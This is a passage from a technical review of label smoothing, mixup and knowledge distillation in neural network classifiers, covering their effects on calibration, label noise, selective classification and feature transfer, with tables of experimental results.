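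The higher BLEU score is harder to explain. Translation systems usually choose their output by beam search, which keeps several partial translations, extends each by a token and retains those with the highest total probability. Overconfidence in one token can therefore affect which translations the search keeps, so Müller and colleagues expected better calibration to give better translations. To test this, they varied the temperature of both networks. A higher temperature improved the one-hot network's calibration and raised its BLEU score slightly, but not to the smoothed network's level. Changing the smoothed network's temperature worsened both its calibration and its BLEU score.

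Calibration accounts for only part of the gain, and the rest has no established explanation. The one-hot network had lower NLL than the smoothed network at every temperature, so rescaling the logits by a single temperature cannot undo smoothing's effect on the probabilities.

### Smoothing when some labels are wrong

Label smoothing has the same average effect as replacing a share α of the labels with random ones, which should make the problem of wrong labels worse. It might also help, because it keeps the network from becoming very confident in any label. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 20% of its labels are random draws from all ten. A clear photograph of a cat then has the label "cat" with probability 0.82 and each other label with probability 0.02. Smoothing with α = 0.1 changes these probabilities to 0.748 and 0.028, which are further from the correct values of 1 and 0. A developer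 who knew the noise rate could instead subtract 0.02 from each class's probability and divide by 0.8, which recovers exactly (1, 0, …, 0). This is called backward correction.

Smoothing still helped in experiments. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and tested on correct labels. With α = 0.1, accuracy rose by 3.0 to 4.1 points for two ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 57.06% to 60.70%. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 70.86% to 71.55% at α = 0.2, and at α = 0.6 smoothing was slightly worse than none. Forward correction, which mixes the uniform distribution into the network's output instead of into the target, reached 73.35%.

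Lukasik and colleagues then looked at the mislabelled training images. Without smoothing, the CIFAR-100 network predicted the true class for 39.9% of them and the wrong label for 17.9%. With α = 0.2, the figures were 53.0% and 8.3%. Smoothing therefore reduced the memorisation of wrong labels and also corrected some predictions that had matched neither label. Calibration improved slightly at α = 0.1, where the ECE fell from 11.1% to 10.8%, but worsened at α = 0.2, where it rose to 15.6%.

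One proposed explanation for the gain from label smoothing is that it pulls the weights towards zero, as weight decay does. In a linear classifier, the part of the loss that comes from the uniform targets is lowest when all the weights are zero. In a toy problem with two clouds of points, flipping 5% of the labels in one cloud moved the boundary towards that cloud. Both label smoothing and an explicit penalty on the weights moved it back. It is an open question whether this also explains the results for deep networks.

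Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that the best α falls as the noise grows and eventually becomes negative. With two classes, flipping each label with probability e has the same average effect as smoothing with weight 2e. Smoothing the flipped labels with weight α then leaves a share (1 − 2e)(1 − α) of the original one-hot target. If the best weight for clean labels is α*, this share should equal 1 − α*, which gives

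α = (α* − 2e) / (1 − 2e).

If α* is 0.2, the best weight is 0.11 when 5% of labels are wrong, 0 when 10% are, and −0.33 when 20% are. A negative weight raises the target for the labelled class above 1 and makes the other targets negative. With three classes and α = −0.3, "cat" becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). The network's outputs are still ordinary probabilities, but the negative targets lower the loss when the network gives dog and truck very little probability.

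They tested positive and negative weights on networks with different shares of wrong labels. The table shows test accuracy on correct labels.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.08% | 87.13% | 88.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 80.42% | 81.50% | 84.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 75.34% | 74.21% | 77.22% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.03% | 54.26% | 58.35% |
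| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.11% | 41.57% | 46.38% |

Negative smoothing was best in all five rows, and ordinary smoothing beat one-hot labels in four. The comparison is somewhat biased toward both kinds of smoothing, because for each weight Wei and colleagues reported the better of two runs, one from scratch and one that started from a network already trained on ordinary cross-entropy. Starting from a trained network probably matters for negative weights, because networks tend to learn the correct labels first, and negative smoothing then makes them more confident in what they have learned.

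Very heavy smoothing can also help. In *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, Lu, Xu and He (2023) found that smoothing worked best on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at α = 0.8 to 0.9 when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. At α = 0.9 with ten classes, the target is 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each of the others. They found that such weak targets keep the network's weights close to their starting values, which makes it less able to memorise individual wrong labels. They also found that negative smoothing weights beat one-hot labels. The formula from Wei and colleagues does not predict the success of heavy smoothing because it describes the average loss and leaves out memorisation.

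Light smoothing can also reduce accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a small network on MNIST, targets of 0.90 or 0.95 for the labelled class helped only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With more noise, they reduced accuracy by up to 8% compared with one-hot labels. Lukasik and colleagues, by contrast, measured gains at 20% noise. The two studies differ in their data, networks and use of weight decay, so the noise rate alone is not enough to predict whether α = 0.1 will help.

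When a dataset has many wrong labels, methods designed for label noise work much better than either positive or negative label smoothing. With 60% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured a best accuracy of 74.0% for ordinary cross-entropy, 75.0% for positive smoothing and 77.8% for negative smoothing. The early-learning regularisation of Liu, Razavian and colleagues, which pulls each output towards the network's earlier outputs, reached 88.9%.

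### Mixup

Mixup softens the target and changes the image to match. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training only on blends of two randomly chosen examples:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and q̃ = λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the images, q₁ and q₂ their one-hot targets, and λ a random number between 0 and 1. If λ = 0.7, a cat and a dog become an image made of 70% of the cat's pixel values and 30% of the dog's, with the target (0.7, 0.3, 0). A setting s controls how λ varies, through a Beta(s, s) distribution. At s = 1 all values are equally likely, and as s approaches 0 nearly every blend is almost entirely one image.

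Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their targets, is closely related to label smoothing. For a fixed first image with weight λ, the average target over all possible second images is λ times the first image's one-hot target plus 1 − λ times the class frequencies. If the classes are equally common, this is the label smoothing formula with α = 1 − λ. The average image likewise moves towards the mean of the dataset. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows more generally that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on transformed images and labels with added random perturbations that average to zero.

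Mixup improves accuracy more than smoothing does. On CIFAR-100, it cut the test error of a ResNet-18 from 25.6% to 21.1%, and of a WideResNet from 19.4% to 17.5%. On ImageNet, it cut the error of a ResNet-50 by only 0.2 points after 90 epochs, but by 1.5 points after 200, from 23.6% to 22.1%. Mixup can increase the error of small networks. On a dataset of spoken commands, it raised the error of a LeNet from 10.3% to between 10.8% and 11.3%, while it lowered that of the larger VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4%.

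Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each part of the method separately to find out which part matters. The figures are test errors at the better of two weight-decay settings.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| One-hot labels, ordinary images | 5.18% |
| Blended images, one-hot label of the nearer image | 5.17% |
| Ordinary images, label smoothing | 5.02% |
| Blended images, label smoothing | 4.98% |
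| Mixup | 4.24% |

Blending the images or softening the labels alone helped little, and combining them recovered only a fifth of mixup's gain. The gain seems to need targets that vary with the image's content, which uniform smoothing does not provide.

Mixup also makes wrong labels harder to memorise, since a network rarely sees the same blend twice. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced with random ones, a network with ordinary training fitted almost all the wrong labels and ended with a test error of 44.6%. A network trained with strong mixup (s = 32) failed to fit 86% of them and ended with a test error of 12.7%.

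Mixup's calibration benefit comes from its soft labels. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that mixup made networks less overconfident on several image and text datasets, usually by more than label smoothing did. On ImageNet, it beat label smoothing for a ResNeXt-101 but not for a ResNet-50. When they blended the images but kept the one-hot label of the nearer one, the calibration benefit disappeared. They concluded that one-hot labels probably cause the overconfidence typical of neural networks. The comparison is good evidence that softer labels reduce overconfidence, but weight decay and training the final layer more slowly also reduce it without changing the labels.

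ECE was lowest with s between 0.2 and 0.4. At higher values, too much blending made the networks underconfident. Thulasidasan and colleagues link this underconfidence to blends that look like a real image of some class but have a different, softer target.

A network that minimises the mixup loss does not always learn the right outputs for unblended images. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives a dataset where it fails, but also proves that it succeeds under mild conditions if the model is flexible enough. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that a less flexible model can fail even on very simple data. In its example, the inputs are −1 and 1, and a quarter of the labels at −1 and three quarters of those at 1 are positive. Ordinary training learns these two probabilities exactly. With mixup, the average target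 between the two inputs follows a straight line, so it is 0.625 at the input 0.5. A logistic model that is correct at −1 and 1 predicts 0.634 there. It cannot also match the mixup targets, so mixup moves it away from the correct probabilities.

One-hot training can bring the loss on every example close to 0, but mixup training cannot, because no output gives zero loss on a blended target. For two images of different classes and s = 1, the lowest possible average loss is 0.5. A developer therefore cannot tell from the size of the loss alone whether training has finished, and *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns against simply training for longer.

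## What label smoothing removes from a network

Label smoothing, the most common remedy for one-hot labels, gives all the wrong classes equal targets, so, like one-hot labels, it provides no information about which classes are similar. It can also erase some of what the network had learned about those similarities from the images.

One-hot training pushes the logits of the wrong classes together, as neural collapse shows, but label smoothing usually does so far faster. Suppose a network's dog logit is 2 above its truck logit on a photograph of a cat. Dog and truck have equal targets under both kinds of label, so a gradient step of size 1 on the logits narrows the gap between them by p(dog) − p(truck). Late in one-hot training, the cat logit might lead dog by 9 and truck by 11. The probabilities of dog and truck are then 0.00012 and 0.00002, so the gap barely moves. With α = 0.1 and three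 classes, smoothing holds the cat logit about 3.3 above the others. If it leads dog by 2.33 and truck by 4.33, the probabilities are 0.088 and 0.012, and the gap shrinks about 700 times as fast.

### Tight clusters

Müller and colleagues looked for this effect in the penultimate layer. Each class has its own vector of last-layer weights, which they call a template, and the logit for class k is the product of the activations x and the template w(k). The squared distance between the two is

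‖x − w(k)‖² = x·x − 2 x·w(k) + w(k)·w(k).

The term x·x is the same for every class, and w(k)·w(k) usually varies little, so a higher logit means the image is closer to that class's template. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, the image is equally far from all their templates.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* projected the activations of images from three classes onto the plane through those classes' templates. With one-hot labels, aeroplanes, cars and birds from CIFAR-10 formed broad clusters. With smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle, although the two networks were about equally accurate.

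*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* compares two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, with a very different one, tench, a freshwater fish. With one-hot labels, the network represented the two groups of poodles close together, and individual poodles varied in how near they were to the tenches, so one could in principle read off how tench-like each poodle was. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc, all at about the same distance from the tench template, and this variation had almost disappeared.

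A plot of three classes out of a thousand could mislead, so Müller et al. also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image produced it. They used 600 images of aeroplanes and dogs, for which the estimate can range from 0 to log 600, or about 6.4. It rose quickly early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above log 2, or about 0.69. At log 2, the logits reveal only whether the image shows an aeroplane or a dog.

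These measurements are from training images. On new CIFAR-100 images, the smoothed network's clusters spread out towards the centre, which may be how the network keeps a useful range of confidence even though its training clusters are tight.

### Smoothed teachers

If smoothing makes the wrong classes look alike, a smoothed teacher should pass less information to its student in distillation. Müller and colleagues tested this on MNIST. A teacher trained with one-hot labels and dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

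The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because smoothing replaced dropout. A second experiment on CIFAR-10 comes closer. Students of teachers trained on one-hot labels beat students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of teachers trained on smoothed labels did no better than the students without a teacher, and sometimes did worse, even though their teachers were more accurate than the one-hot teachers.

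Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion that smoothing makes a network a worse teacher. They agreed that smoothing erases information about how much a poodle resembles a tench, but argued that a student hardly needs it, because the two are easy to tell apart. Toy and miniature poodles are harder to separate, and they argued that the tighter clusters produced by smoothing leave more room between them. In their experiments, smoothing barely changed a ResNet-50 teacher's ImageNet accuracy, which rose from 76.06% to 76.13%. Yet a ResNet-18 student improved from 71.43% to 71.82%, and a ResNet-50 student from 76.33% to 77.05%. Students also improved by more than a point on a dataset of bird species, but there the smoothed teacher was itself 1.6 points more accurate, so the gain may have little to do with the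 shape of the clusters.

The two groups had used different temperatures. Distillation often divides the logits by a temperature T to make the teacher's small probabilities larger. Shen and colleagues used T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the MNIST experiment, the student matched the teacher's logits under a squared loss, which is equivalent to a high temperature. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) varied the temperature with everything else fixed. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of students taught by a ResNet-50.

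| Student | Teacher's labels | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | One-hot | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 71.6% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50 | One-hot | 76.5% | 76.2% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 77.0% | 76.1% | 75.8% |

For the small student, the smoothed teacher is as good as the one-hot teacher at T = 1 and about three points worse at higher temperatures. For the larger student, the choice of teacher matters little at any temperature. Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend using a smoothed teacher at T = 1.

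This explains the MNIST result but only partly explains the one on CIFAR-10, where smoothed teachers at T = 1 were compared with one-hot teachers at temperatures of up to 16. A one-hot teacher can benefit from a higher temperature. On the bird dataset, the best small MobileNet student trained by a one-hot teacher, at T = 2, reached 81.9%, against 81.7% for the best student of a smoothed teacher. A smoothed teacher therefore tends to produce better students when both teachers use T = 1, but has little or no advantage when each uses its best temperature.

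Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the damage at high temperatures to the similarity information that remains after smoothing. Their smoothed teacher still gave other breeds of poodle visibly more probability than unrelated classes. Raising the temperature enlarges these probabilities, which draws the student's poodle clusters back together and cancels the extra separation. Each of the ten classes they measured in the ResNet-18 student moved closer to four similar classes, relative to other classes, when T rose from 1 to 3. But the shift on training images was only 0.4% to 2.8%, which seems small beside a five-point fall in accuracy.

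Another possible cause is that distilling at a higher temperature can move most of a smoothed teacher's target onto the wrong classes, and a small student may have too little capacity to match their nearly equal logits and classify well too. A smoothed teacher that matches its ImageNet targets exactly has a correct logit 9.11 above the other 999, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. At T = 2 the gap halves and the probability falls to 0.09, so 91% of the target goes to wrong classes. A one-hot teacher with a gap of 15 would still give the correct class 0.64 at T = 2.

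### Choosing when to abstain

Smoothing also affects selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining inputs to a person, such as a doctor or a driver. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those. Which inputs it answers at a given coverage depends only on the order of the confidences. Squaring every confidence would make a well-calibrated network poorly calibrated, but the system would answer exactly the same inputs if the threshold were squared too.

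Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes, varying only α within each comparison. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate when the network answered everything, but it made selective classification worse for all three networks, and more so as α rose. At a required risk of 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could answer almost nothing. In one street scene, both the one-hot and the smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed network was far more confident in the error.

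A harder version of the task mixes 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not seen in training. The table gives the risk when each network answers only the 10% of images it is most confident about, calculated from the networks' error counts.

| Network | One-hot | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
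| Vision Transformer | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 6.0% |

Most of the ResNet-50's extra mistakes were on sketches. With one-hot labels, it answered 1,148 sketches and got 74 wrong. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, it answered 1,666 and got 296 wrong. Smoothing hurt less on two small tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks could fit them more easily.

The result is surprising at first, because smoothing does not change the order of the ideal confidences. With ten classes and α = 0.1, it turns a true probability q into 0.9q + 0.01, and a higher q still gives a higher target. A network that learned its targets perfectly would rank its answers just as well as before. Xia and colleagues' explanation concerns networks that have not. Subtracting the ordinary gradient for logit k from the smoothed one leaves

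α(q(k) − 1/K),

where q(k) is the true probability of class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on two images, and the true probability is 0.95 for one and 0.30 for the other. The extra gradient on the cat logit is 0.085 for the first image and 0.020 for the second. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down about four times as hard on the image that the network probably has right, and confident mistakes rise in the ranking.

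The ordinary gradient still works in the other direction. It is −0.05 for the first image and 0.60 for the second, so one-hot training raises the cat logit slightly where the network is right and lowers it sharply where the network is wrong. With smoothing, the total gradients are 0.035 and 0.62. The difference between the two images' gradients falls by only a tenth, from 0.65 to 0.585. This analysis explains the direction of the effect but not why it is so large.

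The measurements support this mechanism. Among test images with the same top probability, the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had a higher top logit on average when its answer was wrong. In the network trained on one-hot targets, right and wrong answers had similar top logits. The smoothed network's logits therefore contain information about its mistakes that its softmax probabilities do not.

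A repair called logit normalisation uses this information. After training, the developer subtracts the average logit from all the logits and replaces the usual confidence with

max z(k) / (Σ |z(k)|ʳ)^(1/r),

choosing the power r on a validation set. Suppose that, out of 1,000 classes, one image has a top logit of 9 and all its other logits are about 0. Another has a top logit of 12, a rival at 9.9 and the rest at about 0. The softmax gives both top classes a probability of about 0.89. With r = 5, the normalised score is 1.00 for the first image and 0.94 for the second, so the second is rejected first. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the one-hot networks on selective classification while keeping any gain in accuracy from smoothing. It made little difference to the one-hot networks, whose top logits contained no extra information.

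### Penalising the largest logit

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, also blame the way smoothing treats mistakes, but propose to change the training loss instead. They show that the smoothed loss equals the ordinary loss plus

α(z(y) − average of all logits),

where z(y) is the logit of the labelled class. This penalty is a sum over the other classes, each of which contributes (α/K)(z(y) − z(k)). Classes with logits below z(y) contribute positive amounts, and reducing those amounts curbs overconfidence. A class whose logit is above z(y) contributes a negative amount, and widening its lead makes the loss smaller. Zhou and colleagues call this part "error amplification".

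Suppose a network mistakes a cat for a dog, with logits of 1 for cat, 2 for dog and −2 for truck. With α = 0.1, the truck term adds 0.10 to the loss and the dog term subtracts 0.033. The penalty's gradient is 0.067 on the cat logit and −0.033 on each of the others, so minimizing the penalty lowers the correct logit and raises the other two.

MaxSup applies the penalty to the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to, so it matches label smoothing when the network is right. In the example, the penalty's gradient is now 0.067 on dog and −0.033 on cat. A gradient step of size 1 narrows dog's lead over cat by 1.46 with one-hot labels, 1.36 with smoothing and 1.56 with MaxSup. Smoothing therefore slows the correction of this mistake by about 7% but does not reverse it.

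Zhou and colleagues trained a small transformer on ImageNet with each part of the smoothing penalty separately. Accuracy was 74.21% with one-hot labels, 75.91% with smoothing, 75.98% with only the helpful part, 73.63% with only the harmful part, and 76.12% with MaxSup. Removing the harmful part gave only 0.07 points more than full smoothing, which is less than the typical variation between runs. MaxSup's advantage over smoothing was clearer in other networks. A ResNet-50 reached 76.41% with one-hot labels, 76.91% with smoothing and 77.69% with MaxSup, with a spread between runs of about 0.1 points.

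### Features for new tasks

Developers often reuse a network trained on ImageNet for a task with different classes. If label smoothing discards differences between images with the same label, the network's features should be less useful for the new task. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50s with each of nine losses in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* Smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. For each of eight other datasets, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen networks' penultimate-layer activations and, separately, fine-tuned the whole networks. Results for five of the datasets appear below.

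| New task | Frozen, one-hot | Frozen, smoothed | Retrained, one-hot | Retrained, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food dishes | 74.6% | 72.7% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 75.2% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Bird species | 55.4% | 53.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Car models | 60.3% | 54.8% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 92.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

With frozen features, smoothing lowered accuracy on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was cat and dog breeds, where 25 of the 37 classes are also ImageNet classes, so sharper boundaries between ImageNet classes help. Retraining the features removed the disadvantage, with average accuracy across the eight datasets at 86.2% for one-hot labels and 86.3% for smoothing. The choice of loss mainly affected the last few layers, which change substantially in retraining.

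Training with one-hot targets can also cause this loss. Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. It was 0.35 for one-hot cross-entropy, 0.42 for smoothing and 0.85 for squared error, which kept one-hot targets. The frozen squared-error network scored only 15.3% on car models. Across the loss functions, greater separation went with worse transfer (a rank correlation of −0.93). The effect of smoothing was among the milder ones.

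MaxSup recovers part of what label smoothing removes. Zhou and colleagues found that the average distance between training images of the same class was 0.311 with one-hot labels, 0.263 with smoothing and 0.293 with MaxSup. In their main test of frozen features, on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.4% with one-hot labels, 74.6% with smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. Searching a wider range of settings for the linear classifier raised these figures to 91.7%, 90.1% and 91.0%, so most of the apparent damage came from a poorly tuned classifier. Across six datasets with the wider search, smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 6.1 points compared with one-hot labels. MaxSup lowered it by 0.7 to 2.9 points on five of them and raised it by 0.6 on the sixth, which contains cat and dog breeds.

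### Smoothing towards similar classes

Uniform smoothing also does not account for how common each class is. Shen and colleagues tested it on three datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. It lowered accuracy in 10 of 11 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. They suggested that giving every wrong class an equal share of the target probability may favour the common classes, but did not test this explanation.

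Liu and JaJa gave larger shares to wrong classes that are more similar to the correct one. They rescaled the distances between classes to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then made each wrong class's share proportional to exp(−βd), where d is its rescaled distance from the correct class. If dog and truck are the only wrong classes for "cat", their distances become −1 and 1. At β = 2, the target for "cat" is (0.9, 0.098, 0.002), and at β = 0 dog and truck get equal shares again.

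The best evidence that similarity itself helps is how the results varied with the similarity measure. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet's calibration error over the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, was 10.9% with uniform smoothing. It was about 5.7% with distances between pixels, 5.1% with distances between the activations of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images), and 2.1% with distances between word embeddings of the class names. Temperature scaling of the one-hot network gave 9.9%. Autoencoder distances did better than pixel distances, and word-embedding distances did better still, for all six combinations of network and dataset. But β is an extra setting that uniform smoothing does not have, and choosing it carefully may account for some of the gain.

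*Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) lets the network learn during training how to share the smoothing probability among the wrong classes. The labelled class always gets 0.9, and each class has its own learned division of the remaining 0.1. Learning the shares with the ordinary loss fails, because −Σ q(k) log p(k), where q is the target and p is the network's output, is lowest when the whole 0.1 goes to the wrong class with the highest probability. The method therefore swaps the target and the output when updating the shares, and minimises −Σ p(k) log q(k). The best shares for a class are then proportional to the network's average output for each wrong class on images of that class. On CIFAR-10, the largest share for dog images went to cat.

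| Dataset and network | One-hot | Uniform smoothing | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, LeNet | 82.23% | 82.55% | 83.79% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 79.98% | 80.66% | 81.19% |
| Animals-10N, ResNet-18 | 85.00% | 86.13% | 86.51% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 83.96% | 84.58% | 85.06% |

Learned shares beat uniform ones on each of these datasets, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Shuffling the shares, so that "cat" favoured truck and ship instead of dog, for example, would directly test whether similarity between classes is responsible. Neither Liu and JaJa nor Chhabra and colleagues include this test in their comparisons. In the closest run, Chhabra and colleagues learned the shares with the ordinary loss, which concentrated them on very few classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.45%, slightly below uniform smoothing, so unequal shares are not enough to produce the gain.

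Chhabra and colleagues also used the learned shares in place of a teacher, giving every image of a class the same target. On CIFAR-100, students trained this way came within 0.5 points of students trained on the teacher's full output for each image. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes, they were 2.2 to 2.8 points behind. Information about which classes are similar can provide much of the benefit of a teacher, but on the harder dataset, information about which classes each image resembled also mattered.

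## Soft targets taken from a trained model

In distillation, the outputs of a trained network (the teacher) serve as soft targets for training another, usually smaller, network (the student). These targets differ from image to image, whereas label smoothing gives every photograph of a cat the same target. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* gives the example of a photograph labelled "cat" for which a trained network outputs 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit.

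### Temperature and the student's loss

An accurate teacher's probabilities are often too extreme to be useful as they stand. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two handwritten 2s. The teacher might give the first a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and the second the reverse. The first 2 looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7, but probabilities this small barely affect the cross-entropy. Rich Caruana and collaborators had earlier avoided the problem by training the student to match the teacher's logits under a squared loss. Hinton and colleagues instead divided the logits by a temperature.

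Zheng and Yang show that dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 10, a ratio of 1,000 between two probabilities shrinks to 1,000^(1/10), or about 2. The table applies this to the first example of a 2, leaving out the other seven digits. The last column shows how much the student's loss increases if the student swaps the probabilities of 3 and 7.

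| Temperature | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 7 | Extra loss from the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.000007 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.726 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.539 | 0.270 | 0.191 | 0.027 |

At T = 1 the swap barely increases the loss, and at T = 10 the increase is about 9,000 times as large. As the temperature rises further, all three probabilities approach 1/3 and the information in the target approaches zero.

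During training, the student's logits are divided by the same temperature as the teacher's. After training, the student uses T = 1. Its loss has two parts:

L = (1 − λ) × (cross-entropy with the one-hot label at temperature 1) + λT² × (cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities at temperature T),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the one-hot part than on the soft part. A small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and they found that it helps if its errors lean towards the correct class.

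The factor T² keeps the two parts in proportion when the temperature changes. Write z(k) for the student's logit and v(k) for the teacher's. The gradient of the soft part, before the factor, is the student's softened probability minus the teacher's, divided by T. The difference between the two probabilities also shrinks as T rises. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, so with K classes and logits that average 0, the student's softened probability is about (1 + z(k)/T)/K. The gradient is then about

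(z(k) − v(k)) / (K T²).

With ten classes and a student logit 2 below the teacher's, the gradient of the soft-target loss with respect to that logit is about −0.002 at temperature T = 10 and −0.0005 at T = 20. The gradient of the one-hot loss does not depend on T, so without a correction, doubling the temperature would cut the relative influence of the soft targets to about a quarter. Multiplying the soft-target loss by T² makes its gradient about −0.2 at both temperatures.

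The approximation also shows that distillation at a high temperature amounts to Caruana's logit matching. At lower temperatures, distillation gives little weight to matching the teacher's very negative logits. These may be mostly noise, because the teacher's own training hardly constrains them, or they may contain useful information. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the exact temperature hardly mattered above 8 for students with at least 300 units per hidden layer. For students with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small student does better without matching the most negative logits.

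### Digits and speech

Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on all 60,000 MNIST training images, using dropout and shifting the images by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units and no regularisation made 146 errors when trained on one-hot labels alone, and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The smaller network was trained on no shifted images, so the soft targets must have transferred some of what the teacher learned from them.

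They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3. Most of these came from the bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to that class's logit, which was much too low. After they raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6% of the 3s right, although it had never trained on one. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best test results, so both figures are slightly optimistic. In a harder version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. Its error rate over all ten digits was 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction.

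This is strong evidence that soft targets can contain information about similarity. A one-hot or uniformly smoothed target gives 3 the same probability on every image of another digit, so a student could not learn what a 3 looks like from those targets. The teacher's targets gave 3 more probability on some 2s and 8s than on others.

The speech experiments used an 85-million-weight network of the type then used for Android's voice search. It assigned each 10-millisecond frame of audio to one of 14,000 classes. An average of ten such networks classified 61.1% of test frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network trained on one-hot labels. A single student distilled from the ten reached 60.8%, which preserved more than 80% of the improvement.

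They also trained the network on only 3% of the data, or about 20 million frames.

| Training data and targets | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All data, one-hot labels | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% of data, one-hot labels | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% of data, soft targets | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With one-hot labels, a network trained on 3% of the data overfitted so badly that Hinton and colleagues had to stop training early to reach even 44.5% accuracy. With soft targets from a teacher model, it converged to 57.0% without early stopping. The teacher had trained on all the data, so its targets for the 3% also reflected what it had learned from the other 97%. The experiment shows how much information soft targets can pass on, but not that a developer with only 3% of the data could do as well by softening the labels.

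### What a one-hot-trained teacher implies

The teachers in these experiments learned from one-hot labels, which do not show which 2s look like 3s, so they must have learned this from the images. A network can therefore learn similarities between classes even though one-hot labels omit them. The omission matters more for a network that is too small, or has too few examples, to learn these similarities on its own.

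A teacher's training affects how much information its outputs contain about similarity between classes. A fully collapsed teacher would give all the wrong classes equal probability on its training images, so its soft targets would be no more informative than uniform smoothing. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that ordinary training often makes teachers so overconfident that their targets lose information about similar classes even after temperature scaling.

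The information may also be hard to see at low temperatures. In *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and measured the correlations between its class probabilities across 10,000 images. They saw no pattern at T = 3, but at T = 10, classes from the same official group, such as types of tree, were clearly correlated.

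### Distillation as learned smoothing

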